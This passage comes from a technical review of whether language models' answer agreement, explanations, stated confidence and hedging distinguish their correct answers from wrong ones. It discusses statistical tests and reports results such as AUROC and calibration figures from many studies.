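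**Welch's test** also tests whether the averages differ, but it estimates the spread of each group separately. This can matter a lot when the smaller group is also the more variable one, as wrong answers may well be. Suppose the invented averages are still 0.72 and 0.60, but the standard deviation is 0.20 for the 75 correct answers and 0.35 for the 25 wrong ones. The pooled test gives t = 2.12 and p = 0.04, while Welch's test gives t = 1.63 and p = 0.11. The pooled test underestimates the uncertainty because the correct answers dominate its estimate of the spread, while most of the uncertainty comes from the average of the few wrong answers. Welch's test is the better default for comparing averages because it performs almost as well as the pooled test when the spreads are equal.

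**The Mann–Whitney test** comes closer to measuring what a user of explanation certainty would want to know. Its statistic, U, is the number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one, so U divided by the total number of pairs is the AUROC. *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) therefore treats it as a test of whether the AUROC is 0.5, and notes that a researcher can choose any other null value. Someone who would only deploy a score with an AUROC above 0.7 could test against 0.7, which is much more demanding than testing whether the score beats guessing.

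**A bootstrap interval** shows how precise an estimated AUROC is. The researcher draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, calculates the AUROC, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, which have an easy formula for the standard error, but AUROC is more complicated. The method is less reliable with small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks to see how often intervals for a model's accuracy contained the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short. They did not test AUROC, but an AUROC based on 25 wrong answers has even less data for one of its groups.

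The bootstrap must draw whole questions rather than individual runs, because five answers to the same question tend to resemble each other. 500 answers to 100 questions therefore contain much less information than answers to 500 different questions. If all five runs of each question receive the same score and the same mark, treating them as separate answers multiplies t by about √5, which turns an insignificant t of 1 into a significant 2.2. Tanneru and colleagues seem to have avoided this error, because their p-values are consistent with one score per question. Related questions cause the same problem. On a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

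**A mixed-effects model** makes it possible to use all the runs, and several language models, in one analysis. Mandujano Reyes describes such a model for accuracy. Adapted to explanation certainty, it could be

$$c_{im}=\mu+\beta\,y_{im}+\alpha_m+\delta_i+\varepsilon_{im}$$

Here c is the certainty of model m's explanation for question i, and y is 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not. α accounts for differences in overall certainty between models, and δ accounts for some questions getting more certain explanations from every model. β is the remaining gap in certainty between correct and wrong answers, and ε is random noise. If the runs were repeated, each would add a row of data, and the analysis would need another term for each pairing of model and question.

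Mandujano Reyes first analysed the six models with a term for each subject, such as physics or law, but none for individual questions. Adding a term for each question reduced the standard error of the comparisons from 0.0157 to 0.0130. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models, also includes a term for each item, because judgments about the same item are not independent. Larger studies need more such terms. *DEPART* (2026) compares 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, and has terms for pairings such as one model with one benchmark. It treats these terms as random draws from a common distribution, because separate estimates for hundreds of pairings would fit the noise.

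A model of this kind could have replaced the original study's twenty separate tests with one estimate of the gap and one confidence interval, plus a test of whether the gap differs between arithmetic and the yes-or-no questions. But unless the researcher splits β in two, it would mix comparisons between right and wrong answers to the same question with comparisons between easy and hard questions.

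## Do repeated explanations agree more when the answer is right?

A question usually has more possible wrong answers than right ones, so wrong attempts should differ from each other more than correct attempts do. *Program-Aided Reasoners (better) Know What They Know* (2023) describes this pattern in sampled chains of reasoning, using sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to measure how similar the chains are. Tanneru and colleagues' agreement formula relies on the same idea. But most later studies have compared only final answers, and the evidence is much stronger for answers than for explanations.

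### Agreement between answers

Xiao and colleagues call the idea the consistency hypothesis. They tested it on eight datasets, comparing short answers to questions, summaries of documents, and database queries written in the language SQL. None of these outputs is an explanation. The hypothesis has three versions, each about the outputs that a model produces when it receives the same input many times:

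- **Sim-Correct:** a correct output is more similar to the other correct outputs than a wrong output is.
- **Sim-Separate:** correct outputs are more similar to each other than wrong outputs are to each other.
- **Sim-Any:** a correct output is more similar to all the other outputs, right or wrong, than a wrong output is.

Only Sim-Any is useful before anyone knows which outputs are correct. Suppose a model answers a question 30 times, giving one answer 20 times and another 10 times. Each output in the larger group matches 19 of the other 29, an average similarity of 0.66, while each output in the smaller group matches 9 of the other 29, an average of 0.31. Sim-Any holds for this question if the larger group is right and fails if the smaller group is right, so using it means assuming that the most common answer is right.

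For each input, Xiao and colleagues drew 30 outputs, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. They mostly measured similarity by the number of distinct words that two outputs share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. Their test then works as follows:

1. Split the dataset's questions at random into groups.
2. In each group, pool the similarities for correct outputs and those for wrong outputs, and run a t-test on whether the first average is higher.
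3. Record the share of groups with p of at most 0.05.
4. Repeat this for ten random splits and average the shares.

Treating the whole dataset as one group tests whether the hypothesis holds on average, while giving each question its own group tests whether it holds question by question. The second test matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

Over whole datasets, the average was higher for correct outputs in all eight cases and for all three versions, and a second set of models gave the same result. The Sim-Any gap was about 0.22 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and 0.15 on Spider, a set of database queries. Support weakened as the groups shrank, partly because small groups contain less data. On Natural Questions, 60% of groups passed when they averaged about five questions each, and on Spider, 80% passed at about four, but the pass rate was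 lower for smaller groups. Large groups also mix easy questions, which contribute many similar correct outputs, with hard ones, which contribute many dissimilar wrong outputs, and this mixing alone can produce a gap in the pooled averages.

Xiao and colleagues then used each output's average similarity to the other 29 as a confidence score. Its AUROC was 0.85 on CoQA (questions about a passage), 0.80 on TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 0.76 on Spider. Average token probability, which needs only one output, scored 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62. Another agreement method, based on how far an output lies from the rest, scored 0.18, 0.20 and 0.31. Values so far below 0.5 suggest that someone entered an uncertainty score as a confidence score. Reversing the score gives 0.82, 0.80 and 0.69, so the new method's lead over older agreement methods is probably small.

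The test has two weaknesses. Thirty outputs form 435 pairs, and each output belongs to 29 of them, so one odd output lowers 29 similarities. A t-test that treats the pairs as independent gives p-values that are too small, and too many groups pass. Mixing temperatures may also create part of the relation between agreement and correctness. A high temperature makes outputs both more varied and more often wrong, so correct outputs could look more alike overall even if they were no more alike than wrong ones at any single temperature. Xiao and colleagues did find a larger gap with mixed temperatures than at a fixed 0.25, and they regard the added variety as helpful. A run at a fixed temperature of 1 would have been a better check, because there is little variety to measure at 0.25.

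Marking answers and summaries by their overlap with a reference text also creates some of the agreement, because two outputs that overlap with the same reference tend to overlap with each other. SQL queries avoid this problem because they counted as correct if they returned the right data. Their AUROC was the lowest of the three but still well above 0.5. Agreement was less closely related to correctness for a model given extra training on SQL queries. Xiao and colleagues suspect that such training makes a model's errors less varied.

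*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) provides clearer evidence that answer agreement and correctness go together. It tests how well the level of agreement on a question predicts whether the majority answer is correct, across twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The rank correlation was positive in all twelve and remained significant after Holm's correction, compared with three of the original study's twenty tests. But no correlation exceeded 0.6, partly because a model can repeat the same error in every sample, a problem that *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) examines.

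### Changing the wording or the context

Resampling answers to the same question reveals only the variation from the random choice of tokens. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) removed that randomness and varied the wording instead, comparing the answers of 13 models on four benchmarks. They discarded paraphrases that were nearly identical to the original and used two automatic methods to check that the rest kept its meaning. Human reviewers judged that 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs had exactly the same meaning.

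Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but it changed whether the answer was right on up to 23% of questions. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-3.5 was right on 80.6% of questions in their original wording and on 82.1% when Faghih and colleagues took its most common answer across all wordings. Yet the two answers differed on 12.7% of the questions.

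Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, left the question alone and put an irrelevant sentence in front of it. Before a problem about the number of visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, they added "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend." They collected 30 outputs for the plain question and 30 with added sentences. Their measure, cross-contextual consistency or C3, is one minus the distance between the two distributions of outputs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. These are the average AUROCs over 16 models:

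| Benchmark | C3 | Repeated runs | Paraphrases | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval (computer code) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

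C3 did best on every benchmark, though its lead over repeating the question ranged from 0.015 to 0.079. Paraphrasing did slightly worse than repetition each time. Wu and colleagues attribute this to paraphrases that change the question's meaning, which may also be a weakness of the original study's sample probing. Stated confidence performed about as well as guessing.

C3 can also miss random guessing, because it measures how much the outputs shift and not how varied they are. If a model guesses at random among four options with and without the added sentence, the two distributions are the same and C3 should be near its maximum. Counting how often each answer appears would reveal the guessing. C3 also compares only the answers, or the whole text on FActScore and the whole program on HumanEval, without separately comparing the reasons behind them.

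### Two methods that use explanations

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, proposed a confidence score for multiple-choice questions that they call stable explanations. The model writes several explanations, and a second prompt asks it how likely each one is to follow from the question. The method then puts each explanation back in front of the model and reads off the probabilities of the possible answers. The confidence in answer a to question q is a weighted average:

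$$\hat{p}(a\mid q)=\frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n\,p(a\mid q,e_n)}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n}$$

Here eₙ is the n-th explanation, ρₙ is the model's estimate that it follows from the question, and p(a | q, eₙ) is the probability of answer a given question q and that explanation.

Suppose the peach problem offers 28 and 6 as options and the model writes three explanations. Two use addition, and each leads the model to give 28 a probability of 0.95. The third uses subtraction and leads it to give 28 a probability of 0.05. The plain average is 0.65. If the model rates the first two explanations at 0.9 and the third at 0.2, weighting by those ratings raises the average to 0.86. The method rates each explanation against the question and then measures how well the resulting answers agree, without comparing the explanations with one another.

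Da and colleagues do compare explanations with each other, using the graphs of smaller questions and answers described earlier. The distance between two explanations is the smallest total change needed to turn one graph into the other. Replacing a step with one of similar meaning counts as a small change, and deleting a step counts for more if the step is unlike the rest of the explanation. The uncertainty score for a question is the variance of these distances.

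Variance is an odd choice here because it measures how unequal the distances are, not how large they are. If every explanation differed from every other by the same large amount, the variance would be zero, just as it would if they were all identical. The average distance would distinguish these two cases.

Da and colleagues tested the score against faithfulness, not correctness, and even there the results were mixed. A good uncertainty measure should correlate negatively with faithfulness. On GSM8K, the score's correlation was −0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B but +0.12 for Phi-4, while the original study's formula gave −0.13 and −0.14. For a version of DeepSeek-R1, the original formula did better, with −0.40 against the score's −0.22.

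### Do explanations add anything to counting answers?

Few studies have directly compared the two kinds of agreement. In the clearest comparison, by Wang and Zhang, the original agreement formula did worse than methods that compare the sampled answers.

Becker and Soatto found that their explanation-based score outperformed answer agreement on average across five benchmarks, with five samples per question for each method. Average AUROC was 0.802 for their score and 0.789 for answer agreement with GPT-3.5, and 0.859 and 0.801 with GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, their score did better than answer agreement on law questions but worse on physics.

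Becker and Soatto's own breakdown of the method suggests that the gain came from using answer probabilities, not from judging the explanations. When they weighted the explanations but only counted the answers, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 averaged 0.767, below the 0.789 for plain counting. When they weighted all explanations equally but used the answer probabilities, it averaged 0.805, almost as high as the 0.811 for both parts together. (The 0.811 combines the better results from two prompts.) Probabilities can break ties between questions, which are common with five runs because the share of runs that give the most common answer can take at most five values. They did not repeat the breakdown for GPT-4, where the gain was larger.

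Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *CoT-UQ*, also improved on existing scores by using the explanation, but they did not compare their method with answer agreement. Their method needs only one response. The model picks out keywords from each step of its reasoning and rates their importance from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of the keywords' token probabilities, weighted by importance. For Llama 3.1-8B on GSM8K, this score had an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.53 for the average token probability of the final answer.

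The low starting point makes sense because once a model has written "17 − 11 =", it will almost certainly write 6, so the final answer's probability reflects little of the model's uncertainty about whether to subtract. The model makes that choice earlier, in the explanation. Sampling several complete responses also exposes the choice, because some runs will add and others subtract. CoT-UQ's gain over the final answer's probability therefore doesn't imply a gain over counting the sampled answers.

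Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, measured answer agreement by removing the answer from a finished explanation and asking the model to state it again. The model gave the same answer for 87.6% of correct responses and 24.7% of wrong ones. Agreement used alone as a yes-or-no score would therefore have an AUROC of 0.81. The 24.7% rate is surprisingly low for finished explanations, and responses without a readable answer may partly explain it.

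The full method combines this check with token-level certainty. On five mathematics benchmarks, its AUROC was 1.8% higher than that of answer agreement over eight samples, although it needed only one explanation and a short extra answer. Adding its measurements to the eight-sample vote improved AUROC by 4.3%. But Yu and colleagues trained their score on responses already marked right or wrong, while vote counting involves no such training. The combined score also includes token probabilities from the explanation, so we cannot attribute the whole 4.3% improvement to the check on the answer.

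Two other methods have the model answer again from part of its explanation. In *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025), the model answered from several intermediate points in its reasoning, and these answers varied less when the final answer was correct. The test used three models on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a method that cuts the explanation short, has the model write the rest again, and checks whether it reaches the same answer. This check typically had a within-question AUROC of around 0.7, and it beat the other scores tested for weighting votes in 15 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that the check's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 across all 20.

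These methods show that an explanation can contain information that a simple vote misses. But they test how firmly a single explanation leads to its answer, so they do not show that agreement between separate explanations is informative.

Explanations can differ even when answers agree. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models gave the same answer to clinical questions 81% of the time on average, but only about 9% of the medical concepts cited by either model appeared in both explanations. The paper compared different models rather than repeated runs of one model. Low agreement between explanations may also reflect harmless variety as well as bad reasoning, since two doctors can reach the same sound diagnosis from different findings.

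A fair test would compare only explanations that lead to the same answer. In the peach problem, it would compare the four new runs that end in 28 and leave out the one that ends in 6. On questions where all runs give the same answer, answer agreement is always the same, so its AUROC is 0.5. If explanation agreement could still separate right answers from wrong ones on those questions, it would add information that answer agreement cannot provide.

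Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, define almost exactly the measure this test needs. They break each explanation that supports the majority answer into separate claims, match the claims in order, and average the similarity over all pairs of explanations. They keep this score separate from how much the answers agree, so researchers could test what each contributes. They have fixed the hypotheses and methods for a study on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, but the paper reports no results from it.

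## Do models say or sound less sure when they are wrong?

In the original study, stated confidence averaged 94.46%, which left little room for wrong answers to score lower. Many newer models are reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, often with several attempts and checks. A reasoning model can express doubt in its stated confidence, the wording of its reply, and its chain of thought.

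### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Two studies of reasoning models seem to contradict each other. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that these models state their confidence more accurately than ordinary models. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that they are usually overconfident, often state confidence above 85% when they are wrong, and can become more overconfident when they reason for longer.

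Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models built on the same four underlying models, each with about 32 billion parameters. After answering, each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three measures: calibration error, AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong). That count is probably a little too high, because two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, have identical figures throughout the main results, presumably from a copying error. Counting them once leaves 27 of 30.

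Calibration often improved much more than ranking did. On TriviaQA, an ordinary model (Qwen2.5-Instruct) had a calibration error of 0.129 and an AUROC of 0.769. Its reasoning counterpart, R1-Distill-Qwen, was about as accurate and had a calibration error of 0.042 and an AUROC of 0.782.

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from around the start of 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They measured calibration but not AUROC, and they compared the models with perfect calibration rather than with ordinary models. A reasoning model can easily be better calibrated than its ordinary counterpart and still be overconfident, as the models in the other study were. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions of which they got about half wrong, their calibration errors were between 0.195 and 0.288.

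The two studies come closer to real disagreement about the effect of longer reasoning. Mei and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini from low to high. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose much more.

An earlier version of the paper, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. With more reasoning, calibration error on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, the accuracy in each bin is zero and calibration error equals the average stated confidence, so o3-mini became 7 points more confident in its wrong answers. This need not make confidence worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones,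 if confidence in correct answers rises as much.

Yoon and colleagues found that calibration generally improved during a chain of thought, but did not reliably improve further when they added the word "Wait" to make models continue past the natural end. Both studies give reason to doubt that extra reasoning always helps, particularly on factual questions, which depend on recall.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured both calibration and ranking. It compared ordinary models with two kinds of reasoning model, one trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning and one trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The table shows some of the results on AIME, SuperGPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice questions) and SimpleQA. Each cell gives the calibration error, then the AUROC.

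| Model | Type | AIME | SuperGPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 0.752 / 0.695 | 0.446 / 0.644 | 0.623 / 0.615 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation | 0.240 / 0.813 | 0.352 / 0.659 | 0.702 / 0.611 |
| Skywork-32B | Reinforcement | 0.183 / 0.928 | 0.298 / 0.665 | 0.624 / 0.615 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 0.570 / 0.798 | 0.427 / 0.645 | 0.515 / 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement | 0.136 / 0.942 | 0.160 / 0.657 | 0.324 / 0.705 |

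On AIME, GPQA and a set of logic puzzles, the reasoning models did better on both measures. On SuperGPQA, DeepSeek-R1 had less than half the calibration error of DeepSeek-V3 but almost the same AUROC. On SimpleQA, imitation training worsened the 32-billion-parameter model's calibration and left its AUROC unchanged.

A model's calibration error can fall because its accuracy rises, even if its stated confidence stays the same. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On AIME, that gives 23% + 57% = 80% for DeepSeek-V3 and 68% + 14% = 82% for DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning model, R1, seems to have had about the same average stated confidence as V3 but was right far more often.

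These comparisons leave out replies in which a model declined to answer. On the two factual benchmarks together, the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model declined 2,492 times, and its two reasoning counterparts declined 76 and 63 times. The reasoning models therefore attempted many questions that the ordinary model declined, probably among the hardest, so the SimpleQA columns compare the models on different sets of questions. Saying "I don't know" is also the clearest way to express doubt, and the reasoning models rarely did it.

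A good AUROC can also come from a crude signal. Ordinary models beat their reasoning counterparts on AUROC in three comparisons, all on multiple-choice questions. According to Yoon and colleagues, the ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when the answer they had worked out was among the options, and to pick the closest option and state 85% when it wasn't. Yoon and colleagues call this an unearned advantage. The difference in stated confidence would still help someone looking for errors, but only on multiple-choice questions.

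### Two results with little or no separation

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, generally saw no clear difference between models' confidence in correct and wrong answers. They tested six open models on four-option multiple-choice questions. For each question, they inserted every option in turn into the conversation as if the model had chosen it, then asked how confident the model was. With each of their three ways of asking, confidence in the four options totaled at least 198% on average. The correct option can account for at most 100%, so a wrong option got about 33% or more on average.

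This result is weaker than it first appears. A model would never have chosen most of these wrong options itself, so the experiment shows how models rate answers attributed to them, which may differ from how they rate their own mistakes. Confidence was lower when the researchers attributed the same answers to the user. The result also comes from a plot that pools all six models. If some models state high confidence throughout and others state low confidence, pooling can hide a difference between right and wrong answers within each model.

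Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, reports an even poorer result on an unusual task. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, had each written a few sentences on whether they were happy. Six models had to match the texts to the writers' ages and genders and state their confidence in each match. These are the correlations between stated confidence and correctness:

| Model | Correlation |
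|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.14 |
| Grok 4.5 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | −0.27 |

Converting Cohen's d to AUROC using each model's accuracy gives about 0.60 for the top result and about 0.33 for the bottom one, GPT-4o's, which means GPT-4o was more confident when it was wrong. Confidence is no better a guide to which models are more accurate. When the texts came without a description of their source, Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%.

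The task is extremely narrow, as Lee acknowledges. Lee scored more than 3,000 responses, but they all concern the same three texts on one topic. The set also goes against stereotype by design, because the 17-year-old wrote the most formal and careful text. A model that associates formal writing with age will be confident and wrong on that text, even if the same association helps it elsewhere. The study shows that models can state more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones when questions are misleading, but not how often this happens.

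### Hedges in the reply

People rarely ask a chatbot for a percentage, so the wording of its reply is usually the only sign of doubt they see. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested whether that wording is informative. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before scoring any responses, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

The researchers asked five open models 142 factual questions: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. Each question had a complete version and one that left out its subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers marked the answers and sorted the wording into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally" or a plain statement) and assertive ("definitely").

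The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. The odds ratio was 2.45 (95% confidence interval 1.53 to 3.93, p = 0.0002), but the AUROC was only 0.56. The following counts, calculated from the published percentages, help explain how all of these figures can be true.

| Wording | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
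| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

The p-value is small partly because there were 1,169 answers, enough for even a modest gap to be significant.

The odds ratio compares the odds of a hedge in wrong and correct answers. The odds are 128/390 = 0.33 for wrong answers and 72/579 = 0.12 for correct ones, so the raw ratio is about 2.6. The published ratio of 2.45 also accounts for differences between questions and between models. An odds ratio does not show how common hedges are. If models hedged in 0.25% of wrong answers and 0.1% of correct ones, the ratio would still be about 2.5, but almost no wrong answers would include a hedge.

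AUROC does depend on how common hedges are. In about 22% of random pairs of one wrong and one correct answer, only the wrong answer has a hedge, so the hedge points to the error. In 8%, only the correct answer has one. In the remaining 70%, both or neither have one, so hedging doesn't distinguish them. Counting each of these ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.22 + 0.35 = 0.57. The published 0.56 also accounts for the assertive level. For an AUROC of 0.80, the models would have had to hedge in 71% of their wrong answers while still hedging in only 11% of correct ones.

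Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, but 75.3% of the errors came without a hedge. That share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nemotron. It would not have been safe to trust an answer just because it had no hedge, since 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong, only slightly below the 44% error rate for all attempted answers.

Removing the subject of a question made little difference to the wording of the answers. The error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%, but hedging in wrong answers rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, an increase that chance could easily explain (p = 0.27). A model that names a tribe without knowing which chief the question is about is guessing, but in most cases the wording didn't show it.

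The models also showed doubt by asking for clarification or declining to answer, which they did on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. Sadi and colleagues excluded these replies from the hedging comparison, much as Zeng and colleagues excluded unanswered questions. The AUROC of 0.56 therefore describes only the wording of attempted answers and understates how much doubt the models expressed overall.

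The coding was also rough, since the middle level grouped "likely" with plain statements, and a finer scale might have separated the answers better. The two raters at first agreed only moderately on the wording (a kappa of 0.498, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), then re-read the definitions and scored it again. Because the prompt asked for concise answers, the replies had less room to express doubt than full explanations would.

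### Hedges in the chain of thought

Reasoning models hedge much more in their chains of thought than in their replies. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, turned this into a score that needs only one response. They count two kinds of expression in the chain of thought: hedges, such as "maybe" or "not sure", and signs of checking, such as "let me check" or "substitute back". The hedge-to-verify ratio is

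$$\mathrm{HVR}=\frac{h}{v+1}$$

where h is the number of hedges and v is the number of checking expressions. The 1 prevents division by zero. Suppose a model working on the peach problem writes "maybe" and "perhaps" once each and checks its result twice. The ratio is 2/3, or 0.67. If it hedges twice without checking anything, the ratio is 2. The idea is that doubt matters less if the model goes on to deal with it.

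Models differ in how they express doubt, so Pandey and colleagues built a separate list of expressions for each model. They began with words that several language models had proposed as typical of hedging or checking, then searched 90 of each model's chains of thought for phrases with similar meanings. The search does not require knowing which answers are correct.

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. When a chain of thought contained no hedges, the answer was correct in 1,330 of 1,384 cases (96.1%), compared with about 80% overall. They also examined the 54 apparent errors and judged that only 8 were clear mistakes by the model, which would raise the figure to 99.4%. But they did not give the answers marked correct the same check, so 96.1% is the fairer figure.

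Only about 5% of all errors in the SELFDOUBT test came with a hedge-free chain of thought, whereas three quarters of the errors in *Wrong with Confidence* came with an unhedged reply. But about 70% of the correct answers in the SELFDOUBT test also had at least one hedge in their chain of thought, so a hedge is weak evidence of an error, even though the absence of hedges is strong evidence of a correct answer. Used as a yes-or-no score, the absence of hedges would have an AUROC of only about 0.63 across all responses.

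The result also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast accounted for 60% of the hedge-free cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash had seven, four of them correct. For these three models, the researchers saw only summaries of the chain of thought, written by the provider's system.

The full ratio does better than the yes-or-no version. These are average AUROCs over the 21 combinations of model and benchmark:

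| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length of the chain of thought | 0.696 |
| Agreement in meaning between ten sampled answers | 0.741 |
| Stated confidence | 0.745 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio | 0.751 |
| Length and stated confidence | 0.775 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio and stated confidence | 0.790 |

The ratio alone was about as good as the model's stated confidence, and combining the two was better than either. But combining stated confidence with the length of the chain of thought did almost as well, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Longer chains of thought have more room for hedges, so the ratio may partly measure length. Pandey and colleagues did not test free-text answers. They warn that a model or prompt that suppresses hedging could distort the score, as could phrases that suggest checking when the model has not checked anything.

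Hedges in the chain of thought may also influence the confidence that the model states afterwards. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove or rephrase the hedges in R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, changing as little else as possible, and then asked R1-Distill-Qwen for its answer and confidence again. On TriviaQA, accuracy stayed the same and calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.109, but AUROC also rose, from 0.782 to 0.837. The model now stated either 95% or 65% almost every time, and it was usually right at 95% and wrong at 65%. Its hedges had kept its confidence more realistic, but without them it could still give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 may have introduced some of its own judgement when editing, so the rise in AUROC is less certain than the loss of calibration.

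### Training a model to signal doubt

Hedging is mostly a by-product of training for other purposes. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, instead rewarded models directly for signalling doubt. In one version, the model states a confidence p after its answer. It receives a reward of 2p − p² if the answer is correct and −p² if it is wrong. If the model has a probability q of being correct, its expected reward is

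$$q(2p-p^2)+(1-q)(-p^2)=2pq-p^2$$

The model's average score is highest when it states its true chance of being right. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct scores an average of 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence, but −0.27 if it states 90%.

Training reduced calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

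If the trained model always stated 35.8% confidence, its calibration error would be even lower, but its Brier score (where lower is better) would be 0.358 × 0.642 = 0.230. It actually scored 0.166, so it must have given higher confidence to correct answers at least some of the time.

In the second version, the model writes a special "uncertain" marker in its chain of thought whenever it reaches a step it may have got wrong. A correct answer earns 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earns 0 points with the marker and loses 2 without it. If q is again the chance of being correct, using the marker pays when 3.5q is greater than 5q − 2(1 − q), which means when q is below about 57%. (This ignores a further penalty for using the marker more than twice.)

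Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Guo and colleagues then added a small program that reads the model's internal state near the marker and decides whether to look up more information. On a development set, the combined system flagged 88.2% of wrong answers, up from 15.1% before training. Of the answers it flagged, 83.2% were wrong, up from 53.5%. For comparison, flagging every answer across the six sets would have been right about 71% of the time, because the trained model got about that share wrong.

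Unlike the final score, the marker can appear at any point in the reasoning, so the system can look up a doubtful fact before the model gives an answer. Untrained hedges also appear early, but a program can't reliably identify which of them matter.

### Does the wording match the model's internal confidence?

A model might hedge no more on wrong answers than on right ones because it does not detect its errors, or because it detects them but does not express the doubt in its wording. To tell which, researchers compare the wording with another measure of the model's certainty, such as how often its repeated answers agree.

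Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They told the models to use hedges when uncertain, so the hedges were not spontaneous. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of new responses that did not contradict it, then averaged this confidence across the sentences containing each phrase. A model could use "perhaps" differently from a person and still pass this test if it used the word consistently.

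Most models did not use hedges consistently. Different phrases had similar average confidence, and the averages changed between tasks. For GPT-5, a phrase's average on one dataset differed from the model's internal confidence by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. The ranking of phrases by confidence was more stable, but mostly because sentences with no hedge ranked as the most confident. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings on different datasets was 0.88 with unhedged sentences and 0.27 without them. This supports counting hedges, as SELFDOUBT does, over trying to judge whether a model's "perhaps" means more doubt than its "probably".

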